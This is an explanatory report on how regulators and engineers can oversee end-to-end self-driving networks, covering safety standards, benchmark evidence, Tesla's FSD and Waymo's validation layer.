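# Overseeing Opaque Self-Driving Systems: Performance, Interpretability and Regulation

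## From separate modules to one trained network: what changes for safety checks

Self-driving software turns data from a vehicle's cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Most developers have built it from separately specified modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, which pass readable outputs to one another. In an end-to-end system, developers instead train a neural network, a program governed by numerical weights rather than written rules, to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. The idea is older than modern deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, which steered a car on real roads from a front camera in 2016. Modular systems were still the most common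 on the road in early 2026, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), but jointly trained designs had reached industry, including Tesla.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, a driver assistance system steers and brakes while a person supervises and stays responsible. Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task without supervision. A Level 3 system may still require a person to take over, so *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), reserves the term "automated vehicle" for Levels 4 and 5. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer means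 it to work. A Level 5 system has no such limit.

### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h towards a parked delivery van, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van 15 metres ahead. A modular system processes this event in four steps, each of which leaves a record.

| Step | Readable output | Who can check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | An entry in a list of objects: "pedestrian", with position and speed | The perception team or its supplier, by comparing the list with recordings in which people have labelled every pedestrian |
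| Prediction | Several paths the pedestrian may take over the next few seconds, with probabilities | The prediction team, by comparing the paths with what real pedestrians did next |
| Planning | A path and speed profile for the car, here hard braking in lane | The planning team, by feeding in an invented object list and looking for the braking |
| Control | Steering angle and brake command | Vehicle engineers on a test track, by measuring whether the car slows as commanded |

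These records make a late stop fairly easy to investigate. If the pedestrian entered the object list half a second after she came into view, the fault lies in perception. If the list was right and the planned path still ran through her position, the fault lies in a later module. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module the main advantage of the modular design. A test laboratory or a crash investigator could do the same analysis as the developer if the company hands over the logs and explains their format. Fixed interfaces also make updates easier. Engineers can verify one part and later replace it without verifying the entire system again, Ullrich and colleagues write, as long as the new part meets its specification.

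The interfaces between modules can leave out warning signs that matter before the pedestrian is visible. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other. Perception correctly marks the road between them as free space, just as it would on a motorway, but the inference that a child may run out between the parked vehicles is missing. Similarly, a pair of feet visible under the van would warn a human driver, but if the object list has no field for such a hint, the planner never receives it.

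A network trained as a whole has no such bottleneck. It turns camera images into a planned path through many layers of arithmetic. The feet under the van may affect that path even though no engineer thought of them, but the only readable records are the images and the path. If the car brakes late, perhaps nothing inside the network responded to the pedestrian. Perhaps something did, but the network had learned from its examples that people at the edge of a van usually wait. Or perhaps hard braking was rare in the training data. Nobody can tell from the log alone which explanation is correct.

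An engineer, or separate software in the car, can still check the path against the road edge and the positions of obstacles, though that software needs its own way of locating the pedestrian. Guan and colleagues point out that even this check becomes hard if the network outputs steering and throttle directly.

### The designs in between

Many systems labelled "end-to-end" keep a good deal of internal structure. UniAD, a research system presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023), has jointly trained modules with readable intermediate outputs. When the pedestrian appears, a "detection query" (a learned vector that responds to newly visible road users) registers her, and a "track query" follows her in later frames until she leaves the scene. A second module maps lanes, dividers and crossings, a third predicts several possible paths for each road user, and a fourth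 predicts which cells of a grid around the car each road user will occupy. Engineers can display all of these outputs.

What passes from module to module, however, is mostly the vectors and not the display. The planner takes a vector that stands for the car itself, adds the navigation command (left, right or straight on), combines it with the network's overhead representation of the scene and decodes a first path $\hat\tau$. A last step then corrects this path with the help of the occupancy grid. It looks for the path $\tau$ that minimises

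$$\lambda_{\text{coord}}\,\lVert \tau-\hat\tau\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t)$$

The first term keeps the result close to the original path. The second grows as the car's position at time $t$ nears a cell marked occupied in the grid $\hat O^t$. The two constants $\lambda$ set the relative weights of these terms.

The pedestrian therefore influences the car in two ways. One is through the grid, where an assessor can check whether her cells were marked as occupied and whether the path moved away from them. The other is through vectors that nobody can read directly, so a correct box around her on an engineer's screen does not prove that the first planned path took account of her.

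Joint training also changes what each module learns. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the purpose of joint training is to let the network find intermediate representations that suit the whole driving task rather than any one subtask. The planner may then learn to allow for the tracker's quirks, so swapping in a more accurate tracker from elsewhere could make the driving worse. Guan and colleagues warn that failures in such unified models can be harder to debug than those in a modular system, and that a model may take shortcuts, relying on the car's own motion and route while underusing what the cameras show.

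Further along the range, the readable outputs exist only during training. Developers often add tasks such as detection because these give the network denser feedback than the driven path alone, then remove them from the version that goes into the car. Guan and colleagues distinguish these training aids from outputs that stay visible while driving, and ask researchers to report which is which. Regulators could usefully ask manufacturers the same, because "the network has learned to detect pedestrians" may mean that the car can log the pedestrians it detects, or only that the network could report them during training. Safety checks can sometimes use outputs that were not intended for them. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a separate safety layer used object detections, lane estimates and scene labels from TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that was not designed for modular use.

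Another group of networks also produces language. Alpamayo-R1, an Nvidia model, writes out a "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is emerging from behind a van. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the language part keeps internal values for everything it has processed, including the camera images and its own sentences. A second network, the action expert, uses all these values to turn random noise, step by step, into the accelerations and curvatures that define the path. The path therefore does not depend on the sentence alone. The sentence could mention the pedestrian while the car brakes because of something else in the image, or the reverse. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the text consistent with the driving, but Guan and colleagues still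 list a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of this whole group of models.

Most models of this kind are too large to run on a car's computer. According to *AutoE2E* (2026), developers almost always respond by training a smaller network to imitate the large one. Explanations from the large model are then weak evidence about the smaller network that actually drives the car.

### Why safety engineering depends on parts

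Showing statistically that a car is safe through test driving takes too long. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, on a type of road with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, a developer would need about 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate an improvement. Vehicle engineers instead split the problem into parts, as set out in ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars.

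The procedure starts with the concept phase, covered by ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), in which engineers identify and classify hazardous events, set a safety goal for each and derive requirements from the goals. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a rating from A to D (the strictest), determines how rigorous the later work must be. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) covers the software development that follows. Engineers design an architecture and its units to meet the requirements, verify each unit, integrate the units and test the finished software. They draw the whole sequence as a V, which runs down from hazards to units and back up through the tests.

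The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Suppose she is 15 metres away, and engineers allow perception 0.2 seconds to report her, planning 0.1 seconds to respond and the brakes 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. At 40 km/h the car covers 5.6 metres in that half second, and at a deceleration of 8 m/s² it needs another 7.7 metres to stop. It therefore stops after 13.3 metres, before it reaches her. Three teams can test the three delays separately, then add them up to check whether the whole car will stop in time. A system is compositional if engineers can work out how the whole behaves from tests of its parts in this way. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that engineers may also divide a strict requirement between redundant parts with lower ratings, if those parts are independent. An example would be a camera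 and a radar that can each trigger the brakes.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and excludes nominal performance. A perception network that runs as built but misses a person in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in this sense. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, where a function works as designed but causes harm because it is not good enough. It applies to both driver assistance and driverless cars.

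When a single network replaces the modules, the hazard analysis survives, because it concerns the car and the street. So do the safety goals, and so does the test of the finished vehicle. The procedure breaks in between, at these steps:

- **Assigning requirements.** Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, concluded that in an end-to-end system the unit, meaning a distinct component that engineers can develop independently of the architecture, no longer exists. There is nothing to which they could assign the 0.2 seconds for detection.
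- **Unit verification and integration.** Without units, both steps collapse into testing the whole. Engineers can stage the event and measure the total stopping distance, but the result holds for the van, the light and the clothing of that test.
- **Tracing a hazard to the software that prevents it.** Researchers may find a group of neurons that responds to pedestrians. Salay and colleagues object that such structure emerges in training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain on slightly different data, so evidence about it may lapse with the next update.
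- **Splitting a requirement between redundant parts.** If camera and radar data merge inside one network, nobody can easily show that the two routes to the brakes are independent. Engineers have to add the redundancy outside it.

Any system that learns to perceive also has a problem at an earlier step, because ISO 26262 assumes a full specification for each component and no one has a full specification of "pedestrian". Developers use a training set instead, which is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues suggest partial rules, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would at least filter out some false alarms. A modular system with learned perception has the same gap, but engineers can contain it by measuring how often the object list is wrong and designing the planner to cope with the errors.

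Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end use. Their analysis predates the current edition of the standard, and a more recent argument is that modular systems can be hard to check too. Whether a pedestrian stops depends partly on whether the car slows, so developers increasingly let prediction and planning feed each other. Ullrich and colleagues observe that checking parts one by one then has limits, because the circular reasoning can lead to bad behaviour even when every value that crosses an interface is permissible. Guan and colleagues prefer to ask which interfaces must stay stable for safety and debugging, rather than whether a system is modular. That question seems more useful because developers can train a system end to end and still keep some interfaces fixed.

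ISO responded to machine learning in December 2024 by publishing ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover insufficient performance. It also gives guidance on datasets, on a causal model of errors and on re-evaluating safety once cars are in use. It doesn't prescribe a detailed method for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because ISO considers that impossible given the range of applications and the pace of change. ISO instead expects developers to build a safety argument for each project. The document doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail, although one annex discusses how to identify software units within systems based on them.

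According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates and other targets for the AI component, but this is not the case at Level 3. The assumption is a bigger problem for end-to-end driving, because one network does all the driving and its target is therefore the same as the whole car's.

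### Three sources of opacity

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian and an investigator asks why. The investigator may get no answer for any of three different reasons, which Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016 for machine learning in general.

Companies may withhold what they know about their systems. Trade secrecy affects both modular and end-to-end systems, since investigators can't use a modular system's object list unless they receive it. Secrecy also hampers researchers. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems from their survey where the technical details were insufficient for comparison. Requiring companies to disclose this information can solve the problem.

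The authority may instead have the files but lack staff who can interpret them. ITF says the relevant skills are concentrated in the private sector and that public bodies face a challenge in building their own. Funding, training and outside experts help with this shortage in a way that more disclosure does not.

In the third case, the opacity comes from complexity. The developer has all the weights and code and employs the experts, but still cannot say why the car did not brake. End-to-end design increases this kind of opacity more than the other kinds.

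An experiment by Ghalan and colleagues shows that secrecy and complexity are separate problems. They trained four small steering networks in CARLA, an open driving simulator, two on clear conditions alone and two on a mix of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. For each position along the road, they took a clear image and a degraded one and considered every blend between the two. They then used a method called bound propagation, which passes that entire range of images through the network's layers and computes a range that must contain the steering output. This let them find, without driving the car again, conditions that made a network trained only on clear weather fail.

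Any assessor with the weights could repeat the calculation, so secrecy is the main obstacle to checking networks like these. But larger networks require more computation, and these four had only about 5,000 to 102,000 neurons and controlled only steering, at a constant 20 miles per hour. The calculation also shows how far the steering can drift without identifying the cause.

Regulators meet these obstacles at different stages. Under type approval, the European method, an authority approves a type of vehicle or vehicle system before sale and can demand documents and tests before doing so. Under self-certification, the United States method, the maker declares that the vehicle complies and the regulator investigates afterwards. Under either method, the regulator cannot obtain an explanation that the developer does not have. It can still judge the system's behaviour through tests, road data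 and safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Licensing an opaque driving system resembles, in part, licensing a human driver, whose thinking examiners cannot inspect either. ITF describes how examiners test a person's fitness, knowledge and practical skill, then issue the licence on trust that the performance in the test was safe enough. But examiners have long experience of how people who pass the test go on to drive, and they have none with a new network. A human licence also covers only one person, while a software update can change the behaviour of every car that runs the network. ITF warns that crashes may then come in clusters with a common cause, a pattern that forecasts based on independent failures would miss.

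## Tesla's switch to a single network and the evidence on performance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, is a driver assistance system that a person must supervise. It used to plan its driving with hand-written code. In late December 2023 Tesla began rolling out version 12, which uses a trained network instead, according to the company update in Shacknews' *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2023 earnings results and conference call transcript*. The release notes, quoted in IoT World Today's *Tesla Issues Sales Warning Amid Arrival of Latest Full Self-Driving Version*, describe a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaces more than 300,000 lines of C++.

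The notes covered only city streets. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla kept hand-written rules for highways until the end of September 2024. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* says version 12 replaced the entire driving stack, but only the later builds of that version did. The notes also don't show how much structure remained inside the network, since "single end-to-end neural network" would also fairly describe UniAD, which still produces lists of objects.

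### What Tesla has described and what outsiders infer

Most of the later detail comes from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI. In a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that the network turns camera video and other sensor data into the next action, with no explicit step for detecting vehicles or road boundaries. The other inputs are the car's speed and motion, audio, maps and the navigation route, according to a translated post by Elluswamy in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). The post also estimates the size of the input, counting each 5-by-5-pixel patch of video as one unit:

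$$\frac{7\text{ cameras}\times 36\text{ frames/s}\times 5{,}000{,}000\text{ pixels}\times 30\text{ s}}{25\text{ pixels per patch}}\approx 1.5\text{ billion}$$

The remaining inputs add little to this, and Elluswamy puts the total at roughly two billion. The network has to reduce all of these inputs to two values, the next steering and the next acceleration. With so many inputs, it could easily learn a false connection. In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy gave the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. He also said in that talk that the two billion figure was an illustration rather than the exact configuration.

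Tesla's cars together produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving data every day, far more than the company can store. It selects rare events using preset triggers, small networks that detect particular scenes, and comparisons of the model's predictions with what then happened. Training also includes reinforcement learning, which Tesla upgraded in version 14.3.1, according to the April 2026 release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026). Tesla also added navigation and routing to the network so that the car can respond to blocked roads, according to the notes for version 14.2.2.5 in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026).

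Tesla kept readable outputs for debugging. Engineers can prompt the same network for objects, traffic lights, road boundaries or a plain-language reason for a decision. They can also request a 3D reconstruction of the scene, which takes about 220 milliseconds, or roughly eight camera frames. According to the translated post, a small language model for plain-language reasoning already runs in version 14. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy called everything except the control actions auxiliary. The 2026 talk goes further, claiming that engineers can trace a wrong action to the piece of reasoning that failed and so give guarantees about rare situations.

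Neither talk offers evidence for that. As with UniAD's boxes, a correct 3D model of a parked car doesn't prove that the steering depended on it. The talks also don't specify which of these outputs a customer's car computes and stores, which an investigator would need to know.

Version 15, which Tesla launched in the United States on November 22, 2026, raises the question for drivers as well. Its new display shows the car's surroundings from above, using video generated by an onboard AI model, according to *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026), a report by the Chinese car-news outlet 网通社. The video would prove what the system has noticed only if the driving decision used the same information, though a driver could take it as proof regardless. A shared image encoder would not be enough to establish that the display and the driving decision use the same information.

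Each car has two chips, each running a copy of the network, and the copies cross-check each other. If one chip fails, the other can drive the car. But because the networks are identical, they will tend to make the same errors, such as misjudging a pedestrian in the same way.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a paper from outside Tesla, puts version 14 at about 30 times the size of version 12. Citing "various reports", it suggests that version 14 may be a mixture of models, in which a learned router picks a specialised sub-network for each situation. Elluswamy says, and 网通社 repeats, that version 15 increases the number of parameters (adjustable weights) from about 1 billion to about 10 billion. The two claims are consistent only if version 12 had about 33 million parameters, which neither source states. The mixture is a guess, but regulators could ask Tesla to confirm it, because a crash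 log would then need to record which sub-network was active.

### Why one network might drive better

Elluswamy argues that modular systems are easier to debug but that their design limits how well they can perform. The 2025 talk illustrates this with two videos of birds on a road. In one, the car waits for chickens to finish crossing. In the other, geese are sitting still, and the car backs up and goes around them. An object list might contain much the same entry, "bird, on road", in both cases, and the planner would miss the difference, just as it would miss the feet under the van. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a literature review, also lists this loss of context as a weakness of modular designs.

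A second mechanism is joint correction of errors. During training, an algorithm works backwards from the error in the final path and calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce it. In a modular system, this calculation stops at the edge of each module. A separately trained detector therefore receives the same penalty for missing a parked car in a side street as for missing one in the vehicle's own lane, unless someone adjusts the penalties by hand. Joint training penalizes missing the car in the lane more heavily because that mistake spoils the path.

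But the tasks can interfere with each other. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) treats perception and planning as competing for the same internal features. Its method trains partly separate sets of weights for the two and then merges them. This improved the driving of HiP-AD, an existing end-to-end model, which suggests that ordinary joint training had limited its performance.

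The third mechanism is data. Every hour of human driving records what the driver did, so a network can learn from it without anyone labelling objects. Hand-written planners improve from such data only when an engineer studies it and changes the code. Elluswamy says that FSD first shipped in China without any Chinese training data, and shows a video of it reversing along a mountain road to let another car pass. However, the videos are selected, and the talks contain no measurements of how performance improves with more data.

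Tesla also made two changes at once, replacing rules with learning and merging perception and planning into one network. One of Elluswamy's favourite examples is a car that crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, a trade-off that is hard to write as code. This is a good argument for learning the planner from human drivers, but it is little evidence on whether perception and planning should be one network, because a modular system can have a learned planner too.

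### Why open-loop scores mislead

Much of the published evidence for end-to-end driving comes from open-loop tests, which replay a recorded drive and measure how far the system's planned path at each moment is from the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

The usual open-loop measure is the average distance, at $t$ seconds ahead, between the planned position $p$ and the recorded position $r$ over $N$ moments:

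$$\text{L2}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p^{(i)}_t-r^{(i)}_t\rVert_2$$

On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, UniAD's planner had an error of 0.66 m by one version of this measure. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own motion but no camera images, had an error of 0.35 m, according to figures collected in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026). Its predicted collision rate was also lower, at 0.37% against UniAD's 0.62%.

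A network with no view of the road did better because most driving is uneventful. A car travelling straight at 10 m/s will usually be about 30 metres further on after three seconds, whatever the cameras show. If a model's planned position is off by 15 metres whenever a pedestrian steps out, and this happens in one moment out of a thousand, these failures add only 1.5 centimetres to the average error. The test also puts the car back in the human driver's position before each new plan, so small steering errors never build up and take it towards the kerb.

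Results also depend on how collisions are scored. Look tested a hand-written planner that collided less often than UniAD's when the test used the car's true outline (0.14% against 0.53%) but more often when it used a coarser box (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarser test misplaced it.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several systems on both kinds of test. The table gives their results on NAVSIM, which scores a short plan against recorded traffic, and on AlpaSim and HUGSIM, which reconstruct real streets and render new camera images as the car moves. Higher scores are better on all three.

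| System | NAVSIM, open loop (0–100) | AlpaSim, closed loop (0–1) | HUGSIM, closed loop (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage (trained in AlpaSim) | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji (trained in AlpaSim) | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |
| openpilot, the base of Lao Siji | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 |

The AlpaSim scores partly reflect whether a system was trained in AlpaSim. HUGSIM is fairer in that respect, since the two AlpaSim-trained systems hadn't trained on it, and DrivoR still falls from first place to fourth. Gao and colleagues also tried training a system to imitate human drivers for longer. Of the variants they compared, this one had the lowest open-loop error but added the most at-fault failures in closed loop. Tesla's engineers seem to have met the same problem. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy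 warned that open-loop performance "might look amazing" without carrying over to how the car drives.

### Replacing the learned planner with a written one

Look tested the value of a learned planner in closed-loop driving. It froze UniAD's trained perception and replaced only the final planner, using sixteen textbook planners in turn. Each combined one method for finding a path with another for deciding when the car should reach each point along it. The replacements received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, but no detailed map. Like UniAD's own planner, they sent six waypoints to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

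Over 436 HUGSIM scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen substitutes scored higher and seven scored lower. The best reached 41.8. Its first stage, hybrid A*, searches for a path that the car can physically steer around standing obstacles. The second adjusts steering and speed over three seconds to minimise a written cost for discomfort, slow progress and closeness to other vehicles. Its advantage depended heavily on what the other cars did:

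| Other car inserted into the scene | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the textbook planner hit it in 13. In scenarios where another car steered toward the test car, UniAD's forecasts failed to predict the turn, and using them did not improve a planner's performance. The textbook planner started more slowly, but this caution explains only part of its advantage, which was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed.

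The readable interface also made the crashes easier to attribute. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Determining whether perception or planning caused those crashes would require repeating the runs with perfect perception, which Look did not do.

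The result shows that UniAD's learned planner made poor use of information from its own perception, but not that modular systems drive better. The textbook planners used perception trained as part of an end-to-end system, so they may have benefited from joint training too. UniAD dates from 2023, and WA-JEPA, a newer end-to-end model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also inserts no pedestrians or cyclists and doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which probably raises the score of a planner that tends to swerve around parked cars.

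Look ran the same planners on nuPlan, a simulator that gives them perfect object positions and a map. On a set of difficult scenarios where other cars react, the best textbook planner scored 79.3 and a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 69.2. The learned planner's score rose to 82.0 when its developers added a rule-based refinement step. On the standard scenarios with non-reacting traffic, the textbook planner scored 90.0, the learned planner 89.9, and the combination 94.3.

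Gao and colleagues found a similar division of labour inside Lao Siji, a system they built for a driving competition, where it came third. It starts from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance model that can keep its lane and follow a car but can't turn at junctions. The researchers froze openpilot's vision network and trained 5% of the weights in simulation, giving the model corrected paths for the positions it had steered itself into. The AlpaSim score rose from 0.377 to 0.907.

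For braking, however, the network still produces a readable estimate of the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and ordinary code limits the car's speed accordingly. When the researchers removed that limit, the number of scenes with at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 out of 433. No change to the training affected these collisions as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to learned braking, since the training never taught the network to slow down and the researchers didn't test whether it could learn to. Even so, Lao Siji without its speed layer did no better than py123d_garage, which doesn't estimate the distance or speed of the vehicle ahead. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes another entrant in the same competition, which uses object detection and road outlines to discard candidate paths that look likely to end in a collision or off the road.

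### Readable outputs as a training aid

Critics have for some time disputed that a system must give up interpretable parts to drive well. In 2023, Hu and colleagues reported that the planner in their UniAD network improved when the network also learned to forecast other road users' motion and the space they would occupy. They attributed the improvement to having chosen and connected these intermediate tasks to serve planning. However, their evidence on planning came from open-loop tests on nuScenes, where Ego-MLP, which uses no perception, later did better.

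Later experiments on harder benchmarks mostly support the finding. *PRIX* (2025) reports that a camera-only model scored 70.4 on NAVSIM when it learned from the driven path alone. Adding object detection, classification and scene labelling raised the score step by step. The results in *MAP* (2025) are more mixed. Removing some modules from an existing system barely changed its results, but the simplified design that followed had a relatively high collision rate, perhaps because it no longer tracked other road users or predicted their motion.

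Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, used perception only to train end-to-end driving models. In one method, a program labelled image regions as road, vehicle, sky and so on, and training then suppressed the driving model's internal features that responded mainly to sky, vegetation and buildings. This improved all six models in the study, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, on a version of NAVSIM that starts some runs from a disturbed position. A second method trained a model to represent two scenes similarly if their detected objects, route and path were similar, and raised DrivoR's score from 46.3 to 47.7. The cars would not need the region labels or detected objects while driving, so neither method gives an assessor a list of objects to check.

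The benefit may also shrink as general-purpose vision models improve. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) trained TransFuser, an end-to-end model, to imitate the features of different vision models, with and without perception tasks. Dropping the perception tasks lowered the score from 88.8 to 86.4 with the least suitable vision model, but only from 89.3 to 89.1 with the best one. If that pattern holds for larger systems, developers will lose one performance reason for training readable outputs, and regulators that want those outputs will have to ask for them on safety grounds.

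In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without testing it. Her strongest cases involve structured data, in which each value already has a meaning. For example, a few readable rules about age and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as a proprietary score that US courts used.

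Camera images are a different kind of data, because a single pixel means almost nothing and a system must interpret millions of them to identify a pedestrian. Rudin discussed image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as black boxes, but identifying a bird in a photograph is far easier than driving. Her objection applies much better after perception, when the planner's input is a table of objects with positions and speeds. Look's results support her there, because a planner with a written cost function beat a learned one when both were given the same table. The example of the chickens and geese shows where her argument is limited, since no planner can use information that the table leaves out.

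### What Tesla's fleet figures can show

Tesla publishes the distance its cars travel between collisions. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Teslas with FSD engaged travel about 5.1 million miles between major collisions off the highway, compared with about 0.7 million for the average US driver. That is a ratio of seven, but the average driver's car is often older and lacks automatic emergency braking. Compared with manually driven Teslas with active safety features, the ratio is 1.7. In a 2026 talk, Elluswamy claimed a factor of two on the same kind of comparison, over more than 10 billion miles.

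These figures measure the combined performance of the network and a human supervisor. A network that would crash every 50,000 miles on its own would reach 5 million miles per collision if drivers prevented 99 out of 100 of those crashes. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so on easier roads or in better weather, but the published ratios don't correct for this. The figures also compare FSD with manual driving. Measuring the effect of the new design would require comparing the software before and after the switch, in similar cars on similar roads.

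Fortune reported data from a crowd-sourced tracker, compiled from volunteers' records, in which city driving improved from 21 miles per critical intervention with the 12.5 versions to 40 with newer software. Tesla had already moved city driving to the network by then, so this was progress within the end-to-end design. The highway records cover driving before and after the switch in September 2024. They showed a large jump, and much steadier improvement when observers counted only from the switch. This is weak evidence that the network helped on highways, because volunteers choose what to report and not every Tesla could run the newest software.

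When a car drives without a human supervisor, its safety record doesn't depend on a person stepping in to prevent crashes. According to 网通社, Elluswamy said on the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 miles on early builds of version 15 without a major incident. The average US driver has one major collision per 0.7 million miles, so would be expected to have about 0.54 over that distance, with about a 58% chance of having none. The record is therefore compatible with the robotaxis driving much better than the average person, about as well, or somewhat worse.

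## Learned systems built with checkable parts: Waymo, General Motors and Mobileye

Waymo, General Motors (GM) and Mobileye also drive with large trained networks, but each company keeps some outputs readable and adds a runtime check, which is separate software that tests planned actions while the car is driving and can block or replace them. Guan and colleagues expect that practical end-to-end systems will need a check of this kind, because the published evidence for these systems consists mostly of benchmark gains rather than formal guarantees. Outsiders can test a runtime check even if nobody can explain the driving network. For example, an assessor can feed it a path that runs through a pedestrian and see whether it rejects the path. On the road, however, the check also needs the pedestrian's position, and how well it works depends heavily on where that information comes from.

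### Waymo's foundation model and validation layer

Waymo operates robotaxis at Level 4. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company once used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, but has since merged them into fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main one, the Waymo Foundation Model.

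Two networks process the sensor data first. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines data over time from the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lane past it may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Both networks feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, produces a map, and generates paths for the car and signals for validating those paths.

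These parts pass each other readable outputs, which are objects, their attributes and "roadgraph" elements that describe the road layout. They also pass learned vectors, and Waymo trains the whole model jointly. As with UniAD, a correct object list therefore doesn't prove that the model used the list to plan the path.

The foundation model is too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate it and gives them the same structure. Waymo also says the car uses the readable outputs for safety checks while driving, so they are useful beyond training.

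A separate validation layer then checks every path before the car follows it. According to the 2026 post, the layer blocks any path that exceeds physical limits, breaks traffic laws or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent. It also calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so an assessor can't review it as a short list of written rules. Waymo doesn't explain whether the layer locates road users with its own software or relies on the signals from the World Decoder. If it relies on the decoder, a pedestrian whom the encoder missed could be missing from both the plan and the check.

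Waymo evaluates its driving with a "Critic", a model that flags poor behaviour in simulation and in road data, to avoid the risk of the driving model "grading its own homework". But Waymo derives the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from one foundation model. If the foundation model represents some kind of hazard badly, the simulator may not generate it and the Critic may not flag it. Before releasing new software, Waymo also uses human judgement and other evaluation methods, which could catch some of these errors.

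To make these checks possible, Waymo pays for lidar, radar, detailed maps and extra computing in each car. Its system is also more complex than one that learns everything from driving data. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Thirumalai gave no test results, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with its head start. Waymo reports far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but this record covers the whole car, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed.

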